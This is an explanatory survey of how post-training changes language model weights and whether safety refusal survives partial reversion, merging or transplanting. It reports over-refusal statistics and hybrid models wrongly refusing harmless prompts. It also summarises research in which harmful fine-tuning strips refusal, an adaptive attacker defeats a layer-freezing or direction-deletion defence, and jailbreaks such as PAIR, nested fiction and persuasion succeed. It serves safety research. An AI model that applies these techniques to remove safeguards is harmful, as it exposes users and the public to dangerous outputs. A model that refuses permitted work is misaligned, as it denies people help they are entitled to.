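# Where post-training changes a language model's weights, and whether alignment survives partial reversion or merging

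## Post-training, weight differences and measures of safety

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. Pre-training on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns the base model into a tuned model, an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares the two kinds of model on the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with state governors, gambling law and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model built on that base, gives his name and the dates of his presidency, then stops.

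In this literature, alignment usually means the trained behaviours meant to make a model safe and helpful. Researchers most often measure refusal of harmful requests. A tuned model has the same architecture as its base, so anyone with both sets of weights can subtract one from the other, move the tuned model part of the way back to the base (partial reversion), or combine it with other models (merging). Whether refusal survives these operations depends partly on which weights post-training changed to produce it.

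### Layers, weights and activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector in two steps.

The attention step moves information between tokens. It multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices (q, k and v) to produce a query, a key and a value. How closely one token's query matches an earlier token's key determines how much of the earlier token's value is mixed in, and an output matrix (o) converts the mixture back to the original format. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) step works on each token separately. Its gate and up matrices widen the vector, a nonlinear function amplifies some entries and suppresses others, and its down matrix returns the vector to its original size. *Localizing Safety Alignment*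 (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) studies models with 28 and 32 such layers. With seven matrices per layer, the 32-layer model has 224, which hold most of its weights.

A model's activations are the vectors that pass from layer to layer. Unlike the weights, they change from prompt to prompt. A study can find a clear sign of refusal in the activations of layer 15 without showing which weights, in that layer or any earlier one, produce it.

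### The stages of post-training

Lambert divides post-training into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on example questions with good answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked one answer as better. The older form of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model to score answers, then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the weights directly on the pairs, without a reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the model attempt problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and reinforces the attempts that succeed.

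Developers use different sequences of post-training stages. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning. The models in *Represented but misread* (2026) include Apertus 1.5 8B, which puts reinforcement learning before DPO and adds a final alignment stage, and a variant of OLMo 3 7B that goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. For a few open models like these, developers have released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) after each stage, so researchers can examine each stage's changes separately. For most models, researchers can compare only the base model with the final one. Safety training can also happen at different stages, since models can learn to refuse from supervised examples or from preference pairs.

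Many experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which takes less compute than full fine-tuning. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to chosen matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, and its rank is the number of independent directions it contains. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, a rank-16 correction has 131,072 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, say LoRA usually trains under 1% as many parameters as the model has. LoRA updates are compact by design, so their compactness is not evidence of how full post-training would have changed the same model.

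### Weight differences, paths and merges

Write θ for the complete list of a model's weights. The weight difference is

τ = θ_tuned − θ_base,

an entry-by-entry subtraction. *Editing models with task arithmetic* introduced the name "task vector" for this quantity and showed that adding or negating such vectors steers a model's behaviour. The straight line between the two checkpoints is

θ(λ) = θ_base + λτ,

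where the interpolation coefficient λ is 0 at the base model and 1 at the tuned model.

Suppose a model has only two weights, which are (0.50, −0.20) in the base and (0.60, −0.50) in the tuned model. Then τ = (0.10, −0.30), and the halfway point, λ = 0.5, is (0.55, −0.35). A λ of 1.2 would overshoot the tuned model, to (0.62, −0.56). If the model multiplies its two weights together, its output is −0.10 at the base, −0.30 at the tuned model and −0.1925 at the midpoint, slightly off the −0.20 that a straight line would give. A real model has dozens of layers with nonlinear functions between them, so refusal need not fade in proportion to λ.

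Both models in a weight difference need to be named every time, because papers use "base" loosely. For one pair, Zong and colleagues subtract the weights of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already been trained on reasoning, from those of RealSafe-R1-7B, the same model after further training on about 15,000 safety examples. That difference mostly reflects safety training. The difference between a raw pre-trained model and a finished assistant also reflects training in formatting, tone, instruction-following and reasoning.

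Merging extends the same arithmetic to several models:

θ_merged = θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

Each τ usually comes from an expert, a model fine-tuned for one skill or behaviour. Suppose a second expert from the same two-weight base sits at (0.40, −0.30), so τ₂ = (−0.10, −0.10). With both coefficients at 0.5, the merged model is (0.50, −0.40), the average of the two experts. The changes to the first weight cancel out, and the second weight moves less than it did in the first expert. Averaging a model that refuses with an expert that has had no safety training therefore applies half of the safety change, as partial reversion would, and also adds half of the other expert's change.

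Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, describes merging as combining networks directly in weight space, with no additional training data and little or no optimization. The networks normally need a common ancestor. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that reordering a layer's hidden units, along with their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged, so two networks trained from scratch may compute the same thing with their units in unrelated orders. Averaging their weights then mixes unrelated units. Models fine-tuned from the same base largely keep its ordering.

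### Change, cause and protection

Claims that safety is located in a particular part of a model combine three questions that need different experiments: where post-training changed the weights, which of those changes cause refusal, and whether protecting that part of the network would preserve refusal through later training. Subtracting the base model's weights from the tuned model's shows only where the weights changed, and a small change may affect refusal more than a large one. To find which changes cause refusal, a researcher has to intervene, for example by copying part of the tuned model's weights into the base model and testing whether it starts refusing. Even if it does, the researcher would still need to test whether protecting those weights preserves refusal through later training.

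Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested that last step. They fine-tuned six aligned models on up to 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs, enough to bring refusal close to zero. They then ran the intact and damaged models side by side and replaced the damaged model's activations at one layer with the intact model's. Refusal came back fairly abruptly once the replaced layer was deep enough, around layer 15 of 32 in a Llama-3.1-8B model. When they froze layers 0 to 17 of that model and repeated the fine-tuning with 100 examples, refusal still fell from above 90% to at most 1%, and the depth at which they could restore it moved to layers 27 and 28. On Llama, the freeze held against ten harmful examples but had failed by twenty-five. Freezing layers is therefore a reasonable precaution against a few bad examples in a customer's data, but it gives poor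 protection against a deliberate attacker.

### How researchers score safety

Most studies test the model on a fixed list of harmful requests, such as AdvBench or the 400 requests in the HarmBench test set. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model explicitly declines, and the attack success rate is the share that gets a harmful answer. The two may not add up to 100%, because some responses are neither, such as lectures, off-topic replies or nonsense.

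The simplest scorer searches for stock phrases. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts a response as a successful attack if it contains none of 30 refusal phrases, has at least ten characters and does not begin with a provider's block or error message. This rule is fast and repeatable, but it classifies an apology followed by full compliance as a refusal, and a tactful evasion as a successful attack.

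The alternative is a judge model, which labels or scores the response. Llama-Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, labels text safe or unsafe. Under the StrongREJECT instructions, a judge decides whether the response refuses (r = 1 if so, otherwise 0) and rates how specific and convincing it is (s and c, each from 1 to 5). The score is (1 − r)(s + c − 2)/8, so a response that doesn't refuse, with s = 4 and c = 3, gets 0.625.

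Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, applied a phrase list, a fine-tuned classifier and a judge with StrongREJECT instructions to eight jailbreaks, which are ways of rewording or surrounding a request to get past refusal. Pooled over three models and 50 requests, four of the attacks had these success rates:

| Attack | Refusal phrases | Fine-tuned classifier | StrongREJECT-style judge |
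|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR (a second model refines the prompt) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Nested fiction | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranks first on this list under two scorers and last under the third. For one of the models, 31 of the 50 selected responses only translated the request back into English, which contains no refusal phrase but doesn't help with the request. The fiction row shows that no scorer is consistently the strictest.

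The same gap appears in work on weights. Lee and colleagues found that matching refusal phrases and using Llama-Guard gave different results for 9,653 of 91,090 responses to harmful prompts. In 92% of these, the response matched no refusal phrase but Llama-Guard rated it safe. Their layer freeze made such responses more common, and two thirds of them contained an explicit legal or ethical warning, so some caution had survived that the refusal rate misses.

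Studies disagree on how reliable the judges are. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), Llama-Guard's labels matched those of human raters on 94.8% of 97 responses, and all five of its errors overstated harm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), with 6,642 human labels on a five-level scale from refusal to full compliance, reports that judges average only slightly better than chance once attacks and target models vary. The difference is partly due to sampling. The second study's human raters labeled only responses that an automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which excludes the plain refusals that any judge gets right.

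A judge's errors are a bigger problem for comparisons between models when the error rates differ from model to model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected score as TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge correctly identifies, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two systems both have α = 0.5 and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet one scores 0.46 and the other 0.60. Models at different values of λ, or merges with different ingredients, may well write differently enough for the judge's error rates to differ. Damaged models are also hard to score because gibberish contains no refusal phrases. Lee and colleagues therefore count a refusal only if the text is reasonably predictable under the intact model,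 which is a rough test of coherence.

Measured safety also depends on the number of attempts. If a prompt succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues point to a published comparison that set one method's best of 392 responses against another's single response. When Nguyen and colleagues sampled one response from Llama 2 7B to each of 50 plain requests, their StrongREJECT-style judge rated none harmful. With 100 responses per request, it rated at least one harmful for half of the requests.

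Testing with fixed prompts also gives little evidence of how a defence holds up against an attacker who adapts. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence, as when an attacker trains only the layers that the defence leaves unfrozen. Lee and colleagues restored refusal on four models by deleting the two strongest directions of the harmful update, but this no longer worked on Llama-3.1-8B when an attacker spread the update over more directions.

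XSTest and OR-Bench test for the opposite failure, over-refusal, with harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open models and found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (r = −0.032). On OR-Bench, Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of toxic ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both measures. Two judge models ranked the systems almost identically on over-refusal (r = 0.990) but far less consistently on harmful compliance (r = 0.356). If a study reports only a higher refusal rate after a change to the weights, the model may have become safer, or it may just refuse more harmless requests.

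### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Much of the search for a small, well-defined part of a model responsible for safety goes back to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. It holds that a model gains nearly all of its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that alignment only teaches it which of the many styles and formats it has already learned to use when it answers people. To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no preference training. Human raters found its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. Only 13 of the training examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests, but the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, though to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

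Vergara-Browne and colleagues have since defined the hypothesis precisely as a claim about how short a program can adapt a pre-trained model to a task. They found that a 151-kilobyte program can be enough for strong performance on some tasks. They tested mathematics, translation and instruction-following, so the result does not directly cover refusal. Lambert rejects the hypothesis as a general account of post-training, arguing that reinforcement learning on a base model can raise its scores across a range of reasoning tests, and that developers now use far more computing power for post-training.

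Even where the hypothesis holds, it is about how much a model has to learn after pre-training. It is a guess that this learning changes only a small share of the weights, because ordinary fine-tuning on a thousand examples can still move every weight in a 65-billion-weight model a little.

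## Measurements of the weight change

Subtracting each weight matrix in a base model from the matching matrix in its tuned version gives a matrix of changes, ΔW. The simplest measure of ΔW is its relative size, which is its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) divided by the norm of the original matrix. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) found relative sizes of 1% to 13% in seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models.

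Two weight changes of equal size can differ in structure. One may consist of a few strong, coordinated adjustments and the other of millions of unrelated ones, and measures of rank try to capture this difference. Updates can also differ in sparsity, which is the share of weights they leave exactly as they were.

### Singular values and rank

Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into simple pieces:

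ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one direction in the incoming vector (v) and adds to one direction in the outgoing vector (u). Its singular value σ is its strength, and σ₁ is the largest singular value. The squared singular values add up to the squared Frobenius norm, so σ² divided by that total is a piece's share of the update's "energy".

The rank of a matrix is the number of singular values above zero. This is little use for real updates, because even a trace of random variation makes every singular value nonzero, so researchers use softer measures. The threshold count is the number of singular values at least 1% as large as the largest. The stable rank is

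(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²,

which is 1 when a single direction has all the energy and equals the full rank when all directions are equally strong.

Take a 100-by-100 matrix with one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1. The cutoff for the threshold count is 0.1, so all 100 directions count and the matrix looks full rank. The squares add up to 100 + 99 = 199, so the stable rank is 199/100 = 1.99. Other measures in this literature fall in between:

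| Measure | Value for the example |
|---|---|
| Threshold count (at least 1% of the largest) | 100 |
| Effective rank (from the entropy of the singular values) | 88 |
| Directions needed for 90% of the energy | 81 |
| Participation ratio (1 over the sum of squared energy shares) | 3.9 |
| Stable rank | 1.99 |

Half of this matrix's energy is in one direction, and the rest is spread across many weak ones. The counting measures mostly describe the weak directions, while the stable rank mostly describes the strong one.

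### The noise baseline

A rank measure is hard to interpret without knowing its value for a matrix with no structure, so Altaf compared each measure with its value for random matrices of the same shape. For new training runs, the baseline was the difference between two random initializations of the same model. For released models, it was a matrix of Gaussian random numbers. In theory, the stable rank of a random m-by-n matrix is close to mn/(√m + √n)², which is a quarter of the maximum if the matrix is square. For the 896-by-896 attention matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the formula gives 224, and the measured baseline was about 225.

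Altaf then trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 instruction examples. Like the example matrix, the update has a few strong directions and a long tail. Its stable rank was 4.5 times lower than that of noise, and its strongest direction had 4.2% of the energy, against 0.6% for noise. The threshold count, averaged over the attention and MLP matrices, put the update at 97.3% of full rank and noise at 99.6%. That comparison alone would suggest that fine-tuning changes weights almost at random, as Altaf reports first thinking. The update is also more concentrated, on average, than the pretrained weights.

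### Controls without alignment content

Being far from noise doesn't make an update distinctive, since almost any product of training is far from noise. To find out whether the shape had anything to do with instructions, Altaf repeated the training on other text, with the same optimizer settings and the same number of tokens. One control used Wikipedia articles, another used Python code, and a third used the Wikipedia articles with the words of each document in random order. The same four runs on SmolLM2-360M gave a second model for comparison. All stable ranks below are fractions of the maximum:

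| Matrix | Qwen2.5-0.5B, threshold count | Qwen2.5-0.5B, stable rank | SmolLM2-360M, stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 99.6% | 0.436 | 0.354 |
| Pretrained weights | 97.6% | 0.178 | 0.140 |
| Instruction update | 97.3% | 0.097 | 0.025 |
| Wikipedia update | 97.2% | 0.093 | 0.020 |
| Code update | 97.5% | 0.094 | 0.034 |
| Shuffled-words update | 94.1% | 0.042 | 0.009 |
| DPO update | 96.6% | 0.053 | not run |
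| DPO update, half the labels swapped | 96.7% | 0.055 | not run |

On Qwen, the instruction, Wikipedia and code updates are indistinguishable. On SmolLM2 they differ, but the instruction update falls between the other two. Python files are long, so matching token counts left the code runs with fewer optimizer steps, about 700 against 1,850. When Altaf matched step counts instead, the code update moved further from the instruction update on both models.

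The shuffled text produced the most concentrated updates, with 9% of the energy in a single direction on Qwen and 21% on SmolLM2. A model can learn little from shuffled articles beyond how common each word is, so a concentrated update does not necessarily reflect a compact skill. Altaf tested whether the update mainly pushes the model towards frequent words, but instruction and code updates did this too, so the concentration remains unexplained.

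The preference-training control bears even more directly on alignment. Altaf trained the instruction-tuned Qwen model with DPO on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the run with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random half of the pairs, which left no net preference to learn. On about 190 new pairs, the properly trained model favoured the preferred answer 65% of the time, and 74% in a second run, while the control was at chance (51%). The weight updates from the two kinds of training still had the same size and almost the same stable rank.

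The updates differed in direction. The cosine between two updates, treated as long lists of numbers, is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.084 between the two proper DPO runs and 0.001 between the second of these and the control. However, the two proper runs shared 16% of their training pairs, which may explain some of their similarity. On Qwen, the cosine was 0.19 between instruction runs with different seeds and data samples, and 0.006 between instruction and Wikipedia runs. So the content of training does affect the direction of the weight change, but a measure of concentration can't detect this effect.

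Altaf trained small models on general instructions and general preferences, and did not test refusal training separately. Refusal data could conceivably give the weight change a distinct shape, but showing this would require the same controls, because training on ordinary text already produces the concentrated shape.

### Thirteen released pairs

Commercial post-training is far longer and more varied than these runs, so Altaf also measured thirteen released pairs of up to 8 billion parameters. Seven were base and instruct versions of SmolLM2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. Three were the successive post-training stages of OLMo 2 1B, and three were coding or mathematics specialists compared with their general-purpose bases. All thirteen had threshold counts of 91% to 99% and stable ranks 1.6 to 27 times below noise. A selection:

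| Update | Size relative to the weights | Threshold count | Stable rank | Stable rank of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, base to instruct | 7.8% | 99.0% | 0.280 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base to instruct | 1.2% | 96.9% | 0.051 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3-8B, base to tuned | 8.4% | 98.0% | 0.082 | 0.373 |
| OLMo 2 1B, base to supervised | 9.8% | 93.9% | 0.080 | 0.336 |
| OLMo 2 1B, supervised to DPO | 0.4% | 90.8% | 0.012 | 0.336 |
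| OLMo 2 1B, DPO to reinforcement learning | 0.3% | 92.2% | 0.013 | 0.336 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from Qwen2.5-1.5B | 156% | 99.0% | 0.200 | 0.432 |

The concentration of the update doesn't consistently distinguish specialists from assistants. Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B has a more concentrated update than the instruct model from the same base, but at 1.5 billion parameters both specialists have less concentrated updates than the instruct model. Altaf concludes that the shape of an update is a property of fine-tuning in general and is not specific to alignment training.

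In the OLMo rows, nearly all the change happens in supervised fine-tuning. The later DPO and reinforcement learning updates are so small that rounding obscures them. Exact zeros make up 39% of the entries in the DPO update and 52% in the reinforcement learning update, and few of the directions in either are stronger than rounding errors could produce. Altaf therefore draws no conclusion about preference training from the very low stable ranks of these updates.

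The OLMo measurements also show why it is necessary to check which base model a checkpoint was trained from. The main released version of the 1B base model was not the parent of the supervised checkpoint. The real parent was a mid-training checkpoint published on a separate branch. The mistake was clear from the cosine between the weights of the released base model and the supervised checkpoint, which was 0.00, but not from rank measures. The difference between these two unrelated models had a stable rank of 0.077, almost the same as the 0.080 of the real update.

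### Sparse updates from reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning usually changes nearly every weight. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reinforcement learning stage that follows changes far fewer. They compared public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, in which they include DPO and other preference training, and counted a weight as unchanged if it differed by at most 0.00001. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, compared with only 6–15% for supervised fine-tuning. Even after more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning directly from the base model, 86% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights were unchanged.

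In the two models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined matrix by matrix, the changed weights were spread across the layers rather than localized in a few. Nearly every matrix had a similar share of changed weights, except the layer-normalization parameters, which rescale activations and hardly changed. The updates also had 99.2% to 99.8% of full rank. A matrix can be both sparse and full-rank. For example, a 100-by-100 identity matrix is 99% zeros and has rank 100.

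The type of training data mattered more than the algorithm. A model needs less adjustment to learn from text it was already likely to produce, so supervised fine-tuning on correct answers the model had generated itself left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on data unlike the model's own output left only about 7% unchanged.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated a DPO run and a reinforcement learning run with every weight frozen except those that had changed the first time. Average scores on reasoning and mathematics rose by 1.6 and 2.4 points. At their usual tolerance, 94.0% and 90.5% of the weights matched those of the original runs. All of them matched at a tolerance of 0.0001, but this is a weak standard because most weights had moved by less than 0.00001. When two runs differed in seed, data and algorithm, 59.1% of the weights that one run changed had also changed in the other,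 compared with 23.0% by chance. Even sparse updates can therefore conflict when someone merges reinforcement-learned models.

### Rounding in bf16

Much of this sparsity comes from how computers store the weights. Most released models use bf16, a 16-bit number format with seven bits for the fraction. It has 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next, so larger numbers are spaced further apart.

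Between 2⁻⁶ = 0.015625 and 2⁻⁵ = 0.03125, representable values are 0.015625/128, or about 0.000122, apart. A weight of 0.02 is therefore stored as 0.0200195, and the next value up is 0.0201416. Adding 0.00005 to the stored weight gives 0.0200695, which rounds back to 0.0200195 because the change is less than half the spacing. For a weight of 0.001, the spacing is only about 0.0000076, so the same change moves it six or seven steps.

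Training software usually keeps a more precise 32-bit master copy, in which small changes can accumulate. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, compared this copy with the lower-precision versions while training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with reinforcement learning. Each time the system sent updated weights to the machines that generate text, the share of weights that had changed since the last transfer was:

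| Number format | Weights changed |
|---|---|
| 32-bit master copy | 99.5% |
| FP16 (ten fraction bits) | 2.4% |
| bf16 (seven fraction bits) | 0.6% |
| FP8 (8-bit format) | 0.07% |

These figures are for one interval between transfers, so they aren't comparable with the 5–30% for a whole training run. They do show that almost every weight was moving, which contradicts the idea that most weights are idle. Only 5–6% of the parameter matrices and vectors had no changed bf16 entries.

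The fixed tolerance in the original count adds a smaller distortion. For weights below about 0.002, bf16 can store changes smaller than 0.00001, but the count leaves those changes out. When Mukherjee and colleagues tighten the tolerance to 0.00000001, the unchanged share falls from 80.8% to 52.5% for one mathematics model and from 96.0% to 71.8% for a preference-trained one, but only from 68.5% to 68.1% for DeepSeek-Math.

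In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recounted the unchanged weights, treating two weights as equal only if their stored bf16 values are identical. Across reinforcement learning checkpoints, 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged, against 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. When they raised the learning rate so that small changes crossed the rounding threshold, most of the sparsity vanished. The difference between the two kinds of training is therefore real, but most weights only appear unchanged because rounding hides small changes.

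### The three-gate account

Rounding applies equally to supervised fine-tuning, so it can't explain why reinforcement learning updates look so much sparser. Zhu and colleagues propose that an update passes through three "gates".

The KL anchor limits how far each reinforcement learning step can move the weights. KL divergence here measures how much a step changes the model's probability distribution over answers. Reinforcement learning reweights answers that the model already gives, and its algorithms usually penalize or clip large shifts, so the divergence per step stays below some small K. Zhu and colleagues show that the length of the weight change is at most about √(2K/μ), where μ measures how strongly the model's outputs respond in the least sensitive direction of the update. This bound covers only a single step, so thousands of steps in the same direction could still add up to a large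 change.

The model's geometry determines where an update changes the weights. A pretrained matrix has a few dominant singular directions, and changes along these tend to alter the outputs sharply, so an update constrained to a small KL divergence should mostly avoid them. The weights are then rounded to bf16. Where the changes are smaller than half the gap between adjacent bf16 values, the stored weights stay the same, and the update looks sparse.

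The evidence for the geometry gate is mixed. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning barely rotates the dominant directions of Qwen3-8B, while supervised fine-tuning rotates them much more, but a smaller update should rotate them less anyway. They also found that visible changes occur less often than chance in the weights that matter most to the dominant directions, and more often than chance in small weights. Rounding alone would produce some of this pattern, because smaller changes survive rounding in small weights.

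In another test, Zhu and colleagues rotated parts of one layer's attention matrices without changing the model's function, then trained it again. The positions that changed in that layer overlapped with those from an ordinary run no more than expected by chance. They take this as causal evidence that geometry determines which positions change. However, the rotation also changes which individual entries are large, so the overlap should also disappear if rounding is the cause.

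A more informative test froze part of a 1.5-billion-parameter model during training. After 500 steps, training only the half of the weights most important to the dominant directions gave an average mathematics score of 55.4, compared with 56.9 for the other half and 58.6 for all the weights. This modestly favours the account. Two preference-trained versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct showed the same low rotation and avoidance of dominant directions, so the account may extend to some alignment training, though these models were trained mainly to follow instructions.

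### Scaled singular values and rotated vectors

Other studies compare the full matrix W before and after post-training instead of examining ΔW. *Timber* (Wu et al., 2025) found that post-training hardly changes the effective rank of W, and took this as a sign that post-training is superficial. Altaf repeated the measurement on Qwen3-0.6B and found that the effective rank changed by 0.13%, while adding random noise of the same size as the real update changed it by only 0.5%. In all seven base and instruct pairs, both real and random updates changed it by at most 0.5%, so little can be inferred about post-training from a stable effective rank.

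He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, make a more detailed claim. Writing the base matrix as UΣVᵀ, with the singular values in Σ, they approximate the tuned matrix as

W_tuned ≈ (UQ)(αΣ)(VQ)ᵀ.

Post-training would then multiply all the main singular values by roughly the same number α and apply the same rotation Q to both sets of singular vectors. For the instruct version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, α was about 0.90 in every type of matrix. For Llama-3.1-8B it was about 0.996, and for Qwen2.5-14B about 0.999. For models trained on long reasoning examples, α was near 1 except in the attention output matrix, where it was between 1.36 and 1.41.

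As a control, He and Cao compared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B and found neither regularity. But Altaf measured the difference between those two models at 156% of the general model's weights, many times larger than any of the base-to-instruct updates. That size alone may explain why the regularities were absent, so noise of the same size as the real update is a better control.

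Some of the scaling results would pass that test and some would not. By a theorem of Weyl, no singular value of W can move by more than the largest singular value of ΔW, so any sufficiently small update would give values of α near 1. Noise would not explain a uniform reduction of 10%, because it tends to make a matrix larger. Independent noise a tenth the size of a matrix would increase its Frobenius norm by about 0.5%. The values of 0.90 and 1.4 therefore need another cause. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a fixed proportion at each training step, could produce the 0.90 without the model learning anything.

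Nearly equal singular values can explain the shared rotation, whatever caused the weight change. As an arbitrary example, suppose a two-by-two diagonal matrix has entries 1.00 and 0.99. Adding 0.004 to the upper right entry and 0.001 to the lower left rotates the left singular vectors by 13.2 degrees and the right ones by 13.3. If the added entries are a and b, and the original singular values are σ₁ and σ₂, the tangent of the sum of the two angles is (a + b)/(σ₁ − σ₂), and the tangent of their difference has magnitude |a − b|/(σ₁ + σ₂). When σ₁ and σ₂ are nearly equal, the first fraction can be large while the second stays tiny, so the two angles are almost the same. Large weight matrices have hundreds or thousands of singular values, many of them close to their neighbours, so small random updates should produce much the same effect.

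He and Cao also tested the rotation by altering the weights. They replaced one set of singular vectors in all the instruct model's attention matrices with the base model's, and accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) fell from 85.1% to zero. Applying the other set's rotation to the replacements restored accuracy to 84.5%. This confirms that the two sets have to match, as in any working matrix, but does not show whether the rotation contains what post-training taught.

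### Size, shape and cause

An update's size and singular values don't determine what it does. Altaf added an update to Qwen3-0.6B's base model that had the same singular values as the real post-training update in every matrix, but random directions. The base model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 59.5% to 5.8%. The tuned model, which has the real update, scored 64.5% in its own chat format.

Energy is also a poor guide to which parts of an update matter. Removing the weaker directions of the same model's update, which held 59% of its energy, lowered accuracy by 4.2 points on 300 GSM8K problems. On the full GSM8K test, shrinking the whole update to about three quarters of its size, a form of partial reversion, raised accuracy from 62.3% to 65.8%. But the base model could already solve most of these problems, so they are a weak test of what post-training added, and neither result can be applied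 to refusal.

The retraining experiment by Mukherjee and colleagues comes closer to showing cause because they intervened on the weights. Training only the weights that had visibly changed was enough to reach similar scores, but training other sets may be enough too. When Zhu and colleagues trained a random 74% of the weights in their model's linear layers, the average score was 56.9, compared with 58.6 when they trained all of them. Neither experiment measured safety.

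Ranking layers by how much they changed can't replace swapping them. The tiny DPO update in OLMo 2 1B may have contributed more to refusal than its size suggests.

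## Experiments that transplant or remove weights

A transplant experiment copies part of a tuned model's weights into its base model to test which of the tuned model's behaviours transfer. If the hybrid refuses harmful requests that the base model answered, the copied weights are sufficient for those refusals when combined with the rest of the base model. A removal experiment deletes some of the tuned model's weights or resets them to their base values. If the model stops refusing but keeps its other abilities, those weights were necessary for refusal.

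Weights can be necessary for a behavior without being sufficient for it, or sufficient without being necessary. Suppose one group of weights detects harmful requests and another turns the detection into a refusal. Both groups are necessary, but copying only one into the base model would not make it refuse. If instead each group could produce a refusal unaided, either would be sufficient, but neither would be necessary, because the model would still refuse after one was removed. Weights can therefore be relevant to a behavior even if transplanting them doesn't produce it or removing them doesn't stop it.

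### Transplanting refusal

Zong and colleagues transplanted weights within two pairs of models. In the Qwen pair, the donor is RealSafe-R1-7B and the recipient is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. In the Llama pair, the donor is saferlhf_ultra_sft, a Llama model fine-tuned on safety data, and the recipient is Llama-3.1-8B. For each pair and each of three benchmarks, they kept 30 harmful prompts that the donor refused and the recipient answered. They then read the hybrids' responses by hand and counted explicit refusals out of 30:

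| Weights copied | Qwen, TwinPrompt | Qwen, SGXSTest | Qwen, AdvBench | Llama, TwinPrompt | Llama, SGXSTest | Llama, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All MLP weights | 19 | 17 | 27 | 21 | 4 | 17 |
| First half of the layers | 8 | 11 | 10 | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| Second half of the layers | 9 | 11 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Copying the MLP weights produced at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying the attention weights. A check with 100 new prompts on the Qwen pair gave a wider gap, 61 refusals to 8. However, the MLP matrices hold about seven times as many weights as the attention matrices in the Qwen model and about four times as many in the Llama model, so the comparison doesn't show that MLP weights matter more, weight for weight. The MLP hybrid also refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts that the donor had wrongly refused, while the attention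 hybrid refused 2.

To find which layers affected refusals most, Zong and colleagues divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers and ran a greedy search. Starting from the recipient, they added the block that most increased the number of refusals, then repeated this step with the remaining blocks. They ran the search for each pair on each benchmark, and the block at layers 8–11 was chosen first in all six searches.

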